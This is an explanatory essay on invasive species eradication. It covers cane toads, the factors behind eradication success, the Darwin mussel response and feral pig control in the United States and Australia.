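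Shine, Alford and colleagues think cold nights hold back the toads in New South Wales, where the front has advanced faster in unusually warm decades. Hawaii has no large stretch of continuous empty habitat, and toads there did not evolve to travel further. Spatial sorting seems to require both inherited differences in how far toads travel and empty habitat for them to keep spreading into. The common-garden tests make it very likely that evolution contributed to the acceleration in the north, but they don't show how much of it evolution caused.

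### What fast travel costs a toad

Shine, Brown and Phillips report that the traits that help toads travel also cause spinal injuries, and that highly dispersive toads die at a higher rate. They take this as a sign of spatial sorting, since natural selection would normally work against traits that make toads more likely to die. But they say the data are too limited to be sure, because nobody knows how dispersal affects how many offspring a toad has in its lifetime.

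Harm to individual toads need not slow the front. Its speed is proportional to the square root of rD, where r is the population's growth rate and D measures how quickly toads disperse. Suppose a new type of toad travels twice as far, which quadruples D, but injuries and deaths halve its r. The product rD still doubles, so the front moves about 41 per cent faster. An individual toad may therefore be worse off in a population that is spreading more quickly.

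### Native predators

Cane toads harm larger animals mostly by poisoning predators that try to eat them. These include snakes, crocodiles and goannas, the large monitor lizards that many Aboriginal people hunt for food. finanzen.at's *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads* (2026) puts the number of native animals killed in the millions. *101 taneydi 200 milyon oldular*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, cites official figures that some local populations, notably in Kakadu National Park, fell by more than 90 per cent or disappeared. Those figures are second-hand and describe only the worst-hit places.

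Some predators have learned to eat toads safely. BlueSci describes crows and kites that flip toads onto their backs to avoid the poison glands, and that leave the skin uneaten. Rakali, large native water rats, cut into a toad near the edible organs and thigh muscles and remove the toxic parts, such as the gall bladder. They choose big toads, and three-quarters of the carcasses came from the largest 3 per cent.

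A predator can learn to avoid toads only if it survives its first encounter with one. A goanna that swallows a large toad may die, whereas one that gets a small dose of poison may fall ill and avoid toads afterwards. Sözcü reports that conservation programmes now teach predators to avoid toads by feeding them small, non-lethal baits before the invasion front arrives. This can save predators, but it doesn't reduce the number of toads.

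### Does removal breed toads that are harder to remove?

The toad studies described here show that toads evolved to travel further, and they identify the expansion itself as the cause, rather than pressure from people hunting them. Control work could also affect how toads evolve. If people kill the toads that are easiest to catch, the survivors could produce offspring that are harder to catch, but none of these studies tested this.

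Heavier removal would change a population faster. In a hypothetical population, half the toads are wary, wariness is fully inherited, and both types breed equally well. If collectors take 40 per cent of the easily caught toads and 20 per cent of the wary ones each year, wary toads make up 81 per cent of the population after five years. If they take 2 per cent and 1 per cent instead, wary toads make up only 51 per cent after the same period.

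Australia has about 200 million cane toads, according to Sözcü, and volunteers collecting toads are unlikely to reach more than a tiny fraction of them. A local effort could remove a much larger share of the toads in its area, but toads arriving from outside would dilute its effect. Partial inheritance would slow any evolutionary change further.

A falling catch is weak evidence that culling has made toads evolve to be harder to catch. The collectors may have taken the easy toads first, leaving those that were always hard to find, or the survivors may have learned to avoid people. To show evolution, researchers would have to raise the offspring of toads from heavily culled and unculled areas under the same conditions and find that those from the heavily culled areas were harder to catch.

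Rabbits are a well-documented case of a pest evolving in response to control. After officials released the myxoma virus in Australia in 1950, rabbits there evolved resistance to it. But the virus at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, over a huge area, so it caused far stronger selection than collecting toads by hand is likely to.

Shine, Brown and Phillips suggest that sorting at the invasion front might also favour toads that are bold or that stow away in cars and boats. This is conjecture too, but such toads would be harder to contain even if nobody had ever tried to remove them.

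### Where the front stood in late 2026

In early November 2026 the toads' western front was about 100 km from Broome, on the coast of Western Australia, according to an ABC News report relayed by UA.News in *Western Australia to create waterless barrier against cane toads*. At 50 km a year, they would reach Broome in two years. In *Cane toads are hopping towards the Pilbara* (2025), Dunlop, Phillips and Dempster also expected them there within a couple of years. Phillips now expects toads to reach the Pilbara, the mining region further south, within two decades unless a planned waterless barrier stops them.

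Individual toads turn up far beyond the front. In late November, The Queenslander's *Cane toad's removal a 'huge relief' for southern state* (2026) described the removal of a hitchhiking toad after a reported sighting near a wetland in the west of Adelaide. Such arrivals don't move the front unless they breed. Urban and colleagues excluded several earlier arrivals south of Port Macquarie, New South Wales, from their analysis because people had carried the toads there and no population had established.

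## How long eradication stays possible

The hitchhiking toad near Adelaide was one animal in one place, so a sighting and a search were enough to remove it. The same method would not work against the 200 million toads further north. The *eradication window* is the period after a release in which eradication is feasible at a cost someone will pay, and it closes at some point between those two situations.

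Eradication can become impossible because crews can no longer find and kill every individual, or because nobody will fund them to try. Enough money can keep it possible for a long time. *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a collection of conference papers on eradication, mentions a campaign against witchweed, a parasitic plant, in North and South Carolina. Over 45 years, the campaign cost more than $250 million and reduced the infested area from 20,000 square km to 28, but did not eliminate the plant.

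Eradication may stop being possible because of elapsed time, the size of the infested area or poor detection. These factors are hard to separate, because a population that has had longer to spread usually covers more ground, and one that is hard to detect spreads for longer and over a larger area before anyone acts.

### The Californian weed records

Much of the advice about area comes from one set of records, covering 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the California Department of Food and Agriculture tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed them in a chapter of the same book. Department staff mapped each infestation, treated it with herbicide, digging or cultivation, and returned repeatedly to check for regrowth. They declared success after three consecutive years without a plant.

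| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Unfinished | Mean hours of work, eradicated | Mean hours of work, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that professionals can usually eradicate a weed infestation smaller than one hectare. Professionals had eradicated about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares, success is very unlikely with a realistic budget. Rejmánek and Pitcairn estimate that an hour of work costs $96, including transport, herbicide and equipment. At that rate, a successful eradication on the smallest plots cost about $6,000 on average. The four largest campaigns had cost an average of $4.1 million,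 and none had finished.

The numbers in each row are small. Most of the successes below one hectare were on plots smaller than a tenth of a hectare, about the size of four tennis courts. Between a tenth of a hectare and one hectare, the department had finished only three of seven campaigns.

The largest successes were also easier than their area suggests. The table uses gross area, which is all the ground that crews have to search. The net area, which is the ground they treat, can be far smaller. In all three successes above 100 hectares it was less than one hectare, so those crews were looking for a few scattered plants. The records contain no case of a dense weed cleared from more than 100 hectares.

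Extra effort does not explain which campaigns succeeded, because in every size class the unfinished ones had used more hours on average. Rejmánek and Pitcairn found that effort also rose with area within individual species, so the pattern isn't only due to the hardest species to eradicate being the most widespread.

### Sites that nobody knows about

Experience with nine Australian weed programmes suggests judging whether eradication is feasible by the number of sites as well as the total area. Under the resulting rule, eradication is feasible if the weed grows at no more than three sites and covers less than 100 hectares in total, and if crews can reach the sites and recognise the plant. The 100-hectare limit draws on earlier work by Rejmánek, so its agreement with the Californian records is not independent support.

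Eradication takes longer when a plant's seeds are long-lived. Crews needed 39 years to rid south-eastern Queensland of bitterweed, an annual that occupied little more than 50 hectares. Repeated arrival is a bigger obstacle, because the species returns even after crews kill every plant. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks the ability to prevent re-entry above infested area and seed life as a condition of success.

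Kochia, another Australian weed, shows how much eradication depends on knowing where the plants are. Landholders in Western Australia had planted the shrub to revegetate salty ground, and it covered 3,277 hectares, more than three times the Californian limit. But the seed seller's records showed where the seed had gone, and in eight years crews cleared kochia from 98 per cent of the affected properties. The work took 15,536 hours, less than five hours per hectare.

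Branched broomrape, a parasite of crops and pasture plants, has microscopic seeds and is in flower for only two or three months a year. Officials found it at one site in South Australia in 1992. By 1998–99 they had found it at 16 sites covering 160 hectares, and by 2002, after more searching, the known infested area had reached 32,850 hectares. Some of that increase came from the plant spreading and some from officials finding existing infestations, in unknown proportions. If most of the plants were already there in 1992, it was too late to eradicate them by the time officials found the first site.

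### Does a fast start matter?

Two papers from 2012 tested the standard advice to respond rapidly, using campaigns against insects and other invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases. In *When are eradication campaigns successful*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) compared four possible influences on success: the delay before work began, the extent of the infestation, how much the authorities knew about the species, and whether the site was an island. They fitted a regression for each of the 16 possible combinations, and the best one included only extent. The regression with only the delay did no better than one with none of the four.

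In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), several of the same researchers then enlarged the dataset and switched to classification trees. To build a tree, a computer searches all the variables for the yes-or-no question that best separates successes from failures, divides the campaigns by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. The team also combined hundreds of small trees to estimate the effect of one variable while averaging out the others.

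| | 136 campaigns | 173 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 66 (49%) | 88 (51%) |
| Variables | 4 | 29 |
| Method | Regression | Classification trees |
| Extent | Significant: local campaigns did best | 67% succeeded below 4,905 hectares, 33% above |
| Delay | Not significant | Success likely with a start within about four years |
| Knowledge of the species | Not significant | Little preparation lowered the odds |

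In the larger dataset, delay mattered most for big infestations. For those above 4,905 hectares, 46.6 per cent of eradication campaigns succeeded if they started within 11 months of detection, compared with 15.2 per cent of those that started later. For invasions that had already lasted 50 years or more, further delay made no visible difference.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two methods detect different patterns. The regression fits a single trend, in which each extra month changes the odds of success by the same proportion. It can easily miss an effect that is strong in the first few years and then fades, or one confined to large infestations. Decision trees can detect both, and they can also use campaigns with missing information, which the regression had to leave out.

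The regression didn't rule out an effect of delay either. The estimated effect was in the expected direction, but the margin of error ranged from a modest benefit of waiting to a harm as large as the one found for extent. Authorities had started 74 per cent of the campaigns within a year, so there were few slow ones for comparison. Where nobody knew when a pest had arrived, the researchers measured delay from the first record. If a beetle had spread unseen for ten years before that record, a campaign that began within a month of it would still count as fast.

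The exact cut-offs in the tree analysis are less reliable than the general pattern. The values of 4,905 hectares and 11 months are the ones that best fitted the campaigns used to build the tree. When the researchers tested the tree on other campaigns, it correctly identified about two-thirds of the successes and a slightly smaller share of the failures, where guessing would get half. They had also required the tree's first questions to be about things managers can influence. Without that requirement, the first question was about habitat, and the success rate was highest in greenhouses and other indoor sites, at 92 per cent.

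### Unfinished and unattempted campaigns

Both analyses count a campaign as a failure if authorities had not declared success by December 2009. This makes large infestations look harder to eradicate than they are. Suppose that every campaign eventually succeeds, but small ones take 5 years and large ones take 15. If agencies start the same number of each kind every year for 20 years, by the end they will have finished 75 per cent of the small campaigns and 25 per cent of the large ones. A researcher who counted the rest as failures would wrongly conclude that area strongly affects whether a campaign succeeds. This problem affects both analyses because 71 per cent of the 136 campaigns began after 1990. The Californian table has the same weakness if readers take "unfinished" to mean "failed".

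The success rates probably understate how much a large area hinders eradication, because agencies seldom attempt what they consider hopeless. The overall rate of about half covers only infestations they judged worth attempting, and the large ones among them probably had some advantage, such as an effective bait or a rich industry to protect.

Neither paper could test the effect of money, although money is half the definition of the window. Cost figures were available for only 35 per cent of the 136 campaigns, and labour figures for only 15 per cent.

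### A worked example

If a species spreads from one point at a steady v km a year in all directions, after t years it occupies a circle of π × (v × t)² square km. The front of a population with constant growth and dispersal settles at a steady speed, as the formula for cane toads showed.

Suppose the front advances 10 km a year and eradication costs $10,000 per square km.

| Years since release | Area (square km) | Cost of eradication |
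|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | $3.1 million |
| 2 | 1,257 | $12.6 million |
| 3 | 2,827 | $28.3 million |
| 4 | 5,027 | $50.3 million |
| 5 | 7,854 | $78.5 million |

Now suppose that the government will pay up to $30 million. It can then afford eradication for about the first 3 years and 1 month. If the species goes unnoticed for two years, the agency has 13 months to identify it, map it, find the money and begin. If it goes unnoticed for three and a half years, eradication will already cost more than the government will pay. Because cost rises with the square of time, the government would have to quadruple its budget to double the time available. Halving the speed at which the species spreads would also double it.

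The example overstates how much delay raises the cost, because in records of past removals the cost per unit of area falls by about 10 per cent each time the area doubles. With that discount, waiting from the first year to the fifth multiplies the cost by about 15 instead of 25. However, the example also assumes that the front stops moving when work begins, which understates the cost.

A rule about years doesn't transfer well between species because they spread at different speeds. An invasion whose front moves 10 km a year passes 1,000 hectares, the area beyond which the Californian campaigns had no successes, after about nine weeks. A weed spreading 100 metres a year takes nearly 18 years to cover the same area. Four years may therefore be far too long for one invasion and more than enough for another. The area limit also varies between species, and island campaigns have removed rats and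 goats from much larger areas.

The same geometry fits the finding that delay stops mattering in old invasions. The invaded area quadruples between the first year and the second, but grows by only 4 per cent between the fiftieth and the fifty-first.

### The mussels in Darwin's marinas

Tides in Darwin, on Australia's north coast, can rise and fall by 8 metres, so developers built marinas with double lock gates to keep the water level steady. On 27 March 1999, divers from CSIRO, the national science agency, were surveying one of these marinas, Cullen Bay, for foreign species when they found a mussel new to Australia, at densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. The same divers had found none when they searched the same spots six months earlier.

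Bax and colleagues, some of whom took part in the response, describe it day by day in another chapter of *Turning the Tide*. The species, a close relative of the zebra mussel that clogs water pipes in North America, threatened a local pearl fishery worth A$40 million. Three days after the discovery, the Northern Territory's cabinet held a special meeting, changed the fisheries law and approved funding. Within five days, officials had closed three marinas and banned boats from leaving.

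Nobody knew which poison would work. In beakers of marina water, chlorine at 12 milligrams per litre took 111 hours to kill every mussel, while copper sulphate at 1 milligram of copper per litre took 38 hours. Chlorine also broke down quickly in the heat and light. The team tried copper sulphate in a smaller marina, where divers found only dead mussels three days later, and then added it to the chlorine already in Cullen Bay. In total, they used 187 tonnes of liquid bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate.

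Boats were the harder problem because the mussels can breed at about a month old, so any boat that had visited could start a new colony within weeks. There were 223 vessels in the three marinas, and another 197 had already gone to sea. The authorities' tracking list grew to 743 vessels. Divers inspected 57 fishing boats at sea so they would not have to return in the middle of the prawn season.

The marinas first reopened too soon. On 12 April, monitoring found no live mussels in Cullen Bay, and some cleaned boats were allowed to leave. Four days later, inspectors found survivors on departing boats, and the marinas closed again. An intensive search found two live mussels among hundreds of thousands of dead ones. Officials treated those spots with more copper, lifted the quarantine on 23 April and gave the all-clear on 8 May.

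The eradication succeeded even though the mussels were already extremely numerous. They occupied about 12 hectares of water that people could shut off with a gate, and divers knew the infestation was new because they had checked six months before. Since the response was fast and the area was small, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. There was little room for delay, because boats were carrying mussels out of the marina before anyone knew the mussels were there.

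### Why agencies wait

Darwin responded unusually quickly, even though the decision was difficult. The quarantine began just before the Easter holidays, and residents, boat owners and tourism businesses pressed the government to limit it. Fish farmers and conservation groups wanted assurance that it would go far enough. People know right away when closing a marina harms them, but those it protects from an invasion may not know they were at risk.

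Agencies also can't be sure that a new species will do harm. Most established alien species have no record of causing any, and an official who spends millions eradicating one of them will appear to have wasted the money. Even if the species was dangerous, a successful campaign leaves the official with no damage to point to as justification.

Opponents can use that uncertainty to stop a campaign. Veitch and Clout describe how animal-ethics campaigners prevented the eradication of a small new population of grey squirrels in Italy, and expect later control to kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have.

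Divided responsibility slows eradication further. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) warns that the risk of failure rises with the number of agencies involved. French and Monegasque agencies, for example, argued over the alga *Caulerpa taxifolia*, which appeared in 1984 on the seabed just off Monaco's Oceanographic Museum. They disagreed first about who was responsible for it, then about whether it would spread, and finally about what to do. The alga eventually covered more than 10,000 hectares off the coasts of six countries.

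When the same alga turned up in California in 2000, public bodies and private partners formed a joint team within six months. Divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and pumped chlorine underneath. The effort cost about $7 million, and the state declared success in 2006. The Californians already knew what had happened in the Mediterranean, so better cooperation between agencies only partly explains the different outcome.

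Eradication can succeed even when many organisations are involved. Nine took part in the local eradication in Darwin, and they answered to one coordinator from the emergency services, who reported to one minister and could rely on a law passed that week.

### When waiting makes economic sense

Waiting can be sensible, because an agency may learn that a species is harmless and save the cost of eradicating it. Suppose the agency finds ten new species, all at the one-year stage in the example above, and one of them will turn out to be harmful. Eradicating all ten now would cost about $31 million. If the agency waits until it can tell which one is harmful, it saves money as long as eradicating that one costs less than $31 million.

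In general, leaving aside damage done in the meantime, waiting to find out whether a species is harmful is cheaper than eradicating it immediately if the cost of eradication rises by a factor of less than 1/p, where p is the chance of harm. If p is one in ten and there is no discount for size, the agency has until a little after the third year to find out. If p is one in four, roughly the rate at which vertebrates taken between Europe and North America became invasive, it has only until the second year.

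Evidence of harm usually arrives much later than that. In Soto and colleagues' model, damage costs peak about 46 years after arrival, when eradication is probably no longer possible. Evidence from other countries is available immediately. Pluess and colleagues note, in the larger of the two 2012 studies, that whether a species is invasive elsewhere strongly predicts what it will do in a new place. In Darwin, that evidence came from the mussel's spread through Asian ports and from the costs its relative had caused in North America.

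The long lag before damage peaks is also the best argument for waiting. Suppose a harmful species would do $100 million of damage, all of it 46 years from now. An economist who discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year would value that damage at $10.6 million today. If the chance of harm is one in ten, the expected damage is about $1.1 million. Spending $3.1 million to prevent it would be a poor investment, although spending $6,000 on a tenth of a hectare of weeds would be an excellent one. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the expected damage rises to $4 million, and spending the $3.1 million becomes worthwhile too. Whether to act now can therefore depend on the discount rate, or on the value placed on a native species that might disappear.

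A calculation like this leaves out the chance that a late campaign will fail. Among the large infestations in the 173-campaign study, about one campaign in two succeeded when it started within 11 months, compared with between one in six and one in seven when it started later. If every campaign cost the same, each success would cost about three times as much after a delay. Some of that gap probably exists because better-run agencies start sooner and also manage the rest of the campaign better, so the effect of delay itself may be smaller.

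Waiting too long to eradicate a harmful species is also a worse mistake than eradicating a harmless one, because it can't be undone. An agency that eradicates a harmless species loses some money, and people could reintroduce the species if they wanted it. When the evidence is unclear, the agency can slow the spread while it investigates, for example by banning the movement of soil, plants or boats from the infested area. Where authorities had imposed hygiene rules of this kind, close to 90 per cent of campaigns covering less than 4,905 hectares succeeded.

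## What an eradication must achieve, tested on feral pigs

An agency can act in time and still fail to eradicate a species. In 1995 two Australian government scientists, Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, published six criteria for judging whether eradication can work and whether it is a better choice than continuing control. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, the online version of a companion paper, apply the criteria to three cases:

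| Criterion | Feral goats, mainland Australia | Rabbits, mainland Australia | Foxes, one nature reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal outpaces increase at every density | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| 2. No immigration | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 3. Every breeding animal is at risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| 4. Animals can be detected at low density | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
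| 5. Benefits exceed costs, after discounting | Probably not | No | Probably |
| 6. The social and political setting allows it | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

Criteria 1 to 3 are essential, and an attempt that fails any of them will not eradicate the pest. Criteria 4 to 6 are desirable. An attempt that fails one of these may still succeed, but it is less likely to, and continuing control may be better value. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, uses a similar list of seven rules and also treats three as critical. None of the criteria is specific to animals, so people can apply them to other self-sustaining hazards, including AI systems.

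Feral pigs on the mainland are a hard test for eradication because farm pigs escape, as farm goats do, and some people profit from having feral pigs around.

### Pigs in North America and Australia

Settlers brought domestic pigs to what is now the United States in the 1500s and often let them forage freely, and some went wild. From the late 1800s, landowners also imported Eurasian wild boar for hunting, and escaped boar bred with the feral pigs. Texas Parks and Wildlife reports an increase from 2.4 million pigs in 18 states in 1982 to about 6.9 million in 35 states in 2016. Agri-Pulse's *War on feral swine gets fresh cash infusion from Trump megabill* gives a more recent figure of six million in more than 30 states, but these totals are too rough to show that the population has fallen.

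Agri-Pulse puts feral pig damage to American farming at about $2.5 billion a year. Munch's *Feral Hogs vs. Farmers* cites federal research that found more than $1.6 billion in damage in 13 states. Claims Journal's *Feral Hog Control* (2022) describes Layne Chapman, a north Texas farmer who first heard of a pig in his wheat in 2006 and stopped planting corn ten years later.

People introduced wild boar to Canada and the United States for hunting and as an alternative to ordinary livestock. Feral pigs occupy about 40 per cent of Australia. *Stochastic population models to identify optimal and cost-effective harvest strategies* (Hamnett, Saltré and colleagues, 2024) gives an Australian total of 13.5 million (range 3.5 to 23.5 million), based on work from the 1990s.

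### The share that crews must remove

Suppose N pigs are alive when a cull begins and crews remove a fraction h of them. The survivors, N × (1 − h), then multiply by λ over the following year, so the next cull begins with λ × (1 − h) × N pigs. The population shrinks only if

λ × (1 − h) < 1, or equivalently h > 1 − 1/λ

If λ is 2.5, crews must remove more than 60 per cent of the pigs every year to shrink the population. If they removed 50 per cent a year, the population would still grow by a quarter annually.

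Pigs breed faster than any other hoofed animal. Texas AgriLife Extension Service's *Feral Hog Population Growth, Density and Harvest in Texas* (2012) gives averages of 1.5 litters a year and between five and six piglets per litter, with sows able to breed at about eight months. Many of the young die, so λ is much lower than those numbers suggest. The estimates still vary widely:

| Evidence | λ without removal | Share to remove each year |
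|---|---|---|
| Texas model, no hunting | 1.28 | 22% |
| Texas trend, 21% growth despite 29% removal | 1.70 | 41% |
| Birth and survival rates of Australian pigs | 1.77 | 43% |
| Measured growth of culled pigs | 1.86 | 46% |
| Texas model, share it requires for zero growth | 2.94 | 66% |

The 1.86 comes from Bomford and O'Brien, and the 1.77 follows from the average rates that Hamnett and colleagues used. In *Simulating Potential Population Growth of Wild Pig*, a separate model of Texas, the pig population grows by 32 per cent a year, which gives a share of 24 per cent.

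The lowest and highest figures in the table come from the same Texas model. Texas AgriLife Extension Service estimated that people removed about 754,000 hogs in 2010, or 29 per cent of a population of 2.6 million, and that they would have to remove 66 per cent to stop the growth. If λ stayed at 1.28, removing 41 per cent would shrink the population by 24 per cent a year, but in the model it still grows by 12 per cent. For the population to grow that fast, the survivors would have to breed or survive so much better after a cull that λ rose to 1.9. For a 66 per cent removal only to stop the growth, λ would have to rise to 2.9.

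Some compensation does happen. On Raoul Island, New Zealand, goats doubled their birth rate during a 12-year eradication campaign. At Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, fewer pigs survived in a heavily harvested population than in a moderately harvested one, but the two populations' growth rates did not differ, perhaps because survivors bred more or because pigs moved in from outside.

Even so, a λ of 2.9 is far above the other estimates, so 66 per cent is probably too high. The 41 per cent may also be too high, because it relies on a growth rate of 21 per cent that is based partly on counts of hogs killed or sold, which rise when more people hunt. From 1982 to 2016 the national population grew by only about 3 per cent a year. If Texas pigs grew at that rate despite 29 per cent removal, the required share would be 31 per cent. A range of 30 to 50 per cent fits the evidence best, so Texans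 were probably removing too few pigs, though the shortfall may have been small.

Eradicating a population by a deadline requires removing a larger share of it each year than holding it steady does. Hamnett and colleagues modelled pigs on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, where bushfires had cut the population from perhaps 5,400 to about 500 and the government was attempting eradication. In the model, crews had to remove about 60 per cent of the pigs a year to cut the population to a tenth of its starting size within ten years, and more than 80 per cent a year to do it within three, though the three-year campaign was cheaper overall.

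### Wary pigs and the cost of the last ones

Criterion 1 requires removal to outpace population growth at every density, which is hardest when few animals remain. In Texas, where pigs are plentiful, shooting them from the air and ground cost about $62 per pig in the first round of a federal pilot programme. On Raoul Island, removing the last five goats cost $10,000 each, and hunters spent 1,000 days finding the final one.

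The records from Kangaroo Island don't show this rise clearly. As numbers fell, trapping and shooting took fewer hours per pig. Hamnett and colleagues expected the opposite, so they dropped the records of the people or organisations responsible for the outliers and refitted their curves. Their cost forecasts therefore depend partly on the assumption that the last pigs are expensive to remove. The records also stop with about 200 pigs still alive, before the stage when crews would expect the steepest rise.

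Trapping can fail criterion 3, which requires every breeding animal to be at risk, if some pigs learn to avoid traps. Suppose that 50 pigs out of 1,000 never enter traps and their young learn or inherit the same caution. Crews trap 80 per cent of the other pigs each year, and λ is 1.77.

| Year | Trappable pigs | Wary pigs | Total | Caught that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 760 |
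| 1 | 336 | 89 | 425 | 269 |
| 2 | 119 | 157 | 276 | 95 |
| 3 | 42 | 277 | 319 | 34 |
| 4 | 15 | 491 | 506 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 869 | 874 | 4 |

Someone who looked only at the catch would think that the pigs had almost gone.

Trappers try to avoid making pigs wary. Sows and their young live in family groups called sounders, and a small box trap may catch two or three while the others watch. Crews now build a large corral around bait over several days so that the pigs get used to it. When a camera shows that the whole sounder is inside, they close the gate by phone. Beasley (2024) reports in *History, Management, and Future of Invasive Wild Pigs* that such traps catch more than 80 to 90 per cent of their targets.

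Using several methods puts more of the pigs at risk. Crews use drones with heat-sensing cameras to find pigs that avoid traps, then shoot them from helicopters. Poison could help too, but bait has been difficult to make safe. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the federal agency that leads pig control, stopped seeking approval for one sodium nitrite bait because songbirds died after eating what the pigs spilled. Texas has registered another poison, Kaput, but APHIS staff consider it too slow for their needs.

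Criterion 4, detection at low density, is hard to meet for related reasons. Crews can fit one goat with a radio collar and follow it to the rest, but this doesn't work with pigs because they are less sociable. Missouri's crews put out bait systematically to find pigs in areas where few remain. Beasley complains that most control programmes do little monitoring and report the number of pigs killed, which can be high even while the population grows.

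### People who bring pigs back

Criterion 2, no immigration, is easiest to meet on islands. Crews removed every pig from Santa Cruz Island, off California, and the sea keeps others from arriving. On a mainland, an agency has to build a barrier or keep killing animals along the edge of the cleared area. In a reserve that Bomford and O'Brien assessed, the initial fox baiting cost $18,000, and baiting along the margins cost about $16,000 a year. They also cite a count of 27 successful insect eradications in California, 15 of them of the same fruit fly.

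In 2025 about 40 feral pigs turned up near Nogales, Arizona, probably having walked from Mexico. But people can move pigs much further and faster, and Beasley describes illegal transport for hunting as a primary cause of their spread to new areas. If a population multiplies by 1.77 each year (λ = 1.77), ten pigs released from one truck become about 170 in five years.

Genetic studies support this account. In Missouri, researchers identified 15 distinct pig populations that resulted from movement within the state and across its borders. *Genetic Population Structure of Wild Pigs in Southern Texas* found mixed ancestry that indicates several introductions and transport by people. APHIS keeps an archive of 52,000 genetic samples, which can help trace where new pigs came from. Police in Michigan and Mississippi have asked the agency to help enforce bans on keeping or moving feral pigs.

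Many people would be worse off if the pigs disappeared. In the Texas survey, people who trapped and sold hogs accounted for 27 per cent of removals, the largest single share. Australia has exported wild pig meat, and Bomford and O'Brien count the loss of that trade as a cost of eradication. Bounties can also give trappers a reason to leave some pigs alive. Suppose a trapper has 1,000 pigs on his land, λ is 1.77, and the state pays $20 for each pig killed. If he kills them all, he earns $20,000 once. If he kills 435 a year, the population recovers each time. He then earns $8,700 a year without having to find the last pig, and his total passes $20,000 in the third year.

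Beasley notes that research has shown that bounties are ineffective against wild pigs, though some agencies still use them. In 1977, the ecologist Graeme Caughley warned that most eradication attempts became "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

### Where states restricted hunting

Several American states have banned pig hunting to remove the reason for releasing pigs. Kansas, Nebraska and New York did so first. Kentucky, which has fewer than 10,000 feral pigs, followed in 2024. Terri Brunjes, a biologist with the state's wildlife department, told Agri-Pulse that all of Kentucky's feral pigs came from people releasing pigs to hunt. She hopes the state will be free of them in five to seven years. By March 2025, Ohio had passed a ban that was to begin that month, Arkansas had shortened its season and Louisiana was adding restrictions, according to that month's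 minutes of the Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies' *Feral Swine Working Group* (2025).

Missouri has the longest detailed record. In 2016 pigs occupied an estimated 459 watersheds there. State and federal agencies set up a joint elimination programme, closed all public land to pig hunting, and supported a law that made it illegal to possess, move or release feral pigs. By 2025 the number of occupied watersheds had fallen by 80 per cent, according to Alabama Extension and Texas A&M AgriLife Extension's *USDA Feral Swine Eradication & Control Pilot Program Final Report* (2025). One of six elimination areas, covering 1.4 million acres, had no pigs left.

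The programme's staff call the hunting closures critical. They may be right, but Missouri also gained a dedicated helicopter, drones and about 40 full-time staff, and nobody has compared it with a similar state that had the same resources but still allowed hunting. Kentucky's and Ohio's bans are too recent to show whether closures are critical.

### The federal programme

In 2014 Congress funded a national programme to reduce the damage from feral pigs. According to APHIS (2026), the agency tries to eliminate pigs where they are few or newly arrived, and to limit the damage where they are abundant. By March 2025 it was working in 32 states and three territories.

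Congress funds this work every year. The 2018 Farm Bill also provided $75 million for a pilot programme in the worst-affected areas. A one-year extension added $15 million, and in 2025 Congress approved another $105 million through 2031.

By March 2025 APHIS had declared nine states free of feral pigs: Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York and Vermont. It was still checking Indiana, Washington and Wisconsin. A state qualifies after two years without a detection. Beasley notes that many of these states had only a few pigs in small areas when the work began, and even there the agency has to keep watching. Pigs have since reappeared in Maine, where crews responded and are monitoring the area.

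In the pilot areas, properties that received help for the whole programme had on average 75 per cent less damage to crops and pasture by the end of the fifth year. That figure comes from the programme's own report, which gives no comparison with untreated properties. The figure is still plausible. Randall's *Wild Pig Populations in U.S. Can Be Managed* describes a University of Georgia study in South Carolina, where the relative abundance of pigs fell by about 70 per cent within two years of the start of control.

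Much less of this work has eliminated the pigs. By 2023, 523 of the 616 properties or groups of properties covered by agreements in Missouri were free of pigs, compared with only 21 of 286 in Alabama, where pigs live in nearly every county. A preprint, *The effect of long-term management on wild pig (Sus scrofa × domesticus)*, found that removal on large properties in the south-eastern states was often too low to offset population growth. Beasley warns that pigs can return to their old numbers within months when crews stop removing them.

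### Costs, access and objections

Criterion 5 is that eradication must be worth more than it costs. Bomford and O'Brien consider a hypothetical campaign that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and brings a benefit of $8 per hectare a year forever. Without discounting, the benefits repay the cost in 20 years if they start at once. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the benefits have a present value of $80 per hectare and the costs $98, so the campaign never pays for itself.

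Missouri's programme does not pay for itself in farm production. Producers there were losing an estimated $486,000 a year to pigs when the programme began, and the pilot funding alone came to $4.5 million. The spending has to be justified by the damage a larger population would have done, the harm to wildlife, and the risk of disease. African swine fever, a viral disease, has reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. If it got into wild herds, it could devastate pig farming, which is worth $7.1 billion a year in North Carolina alone.

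Even holding the Texas population steady would mean removing about 1.07 million of its 2.6 million pigs each year, if the required share is 41 per cent. At $62 each, this would cost $67 million a year, more than four times the pilot programme's current annual budget for the whole country. Private trappers and hunters already bear much of that cost, which is a good argument for letting them continue.

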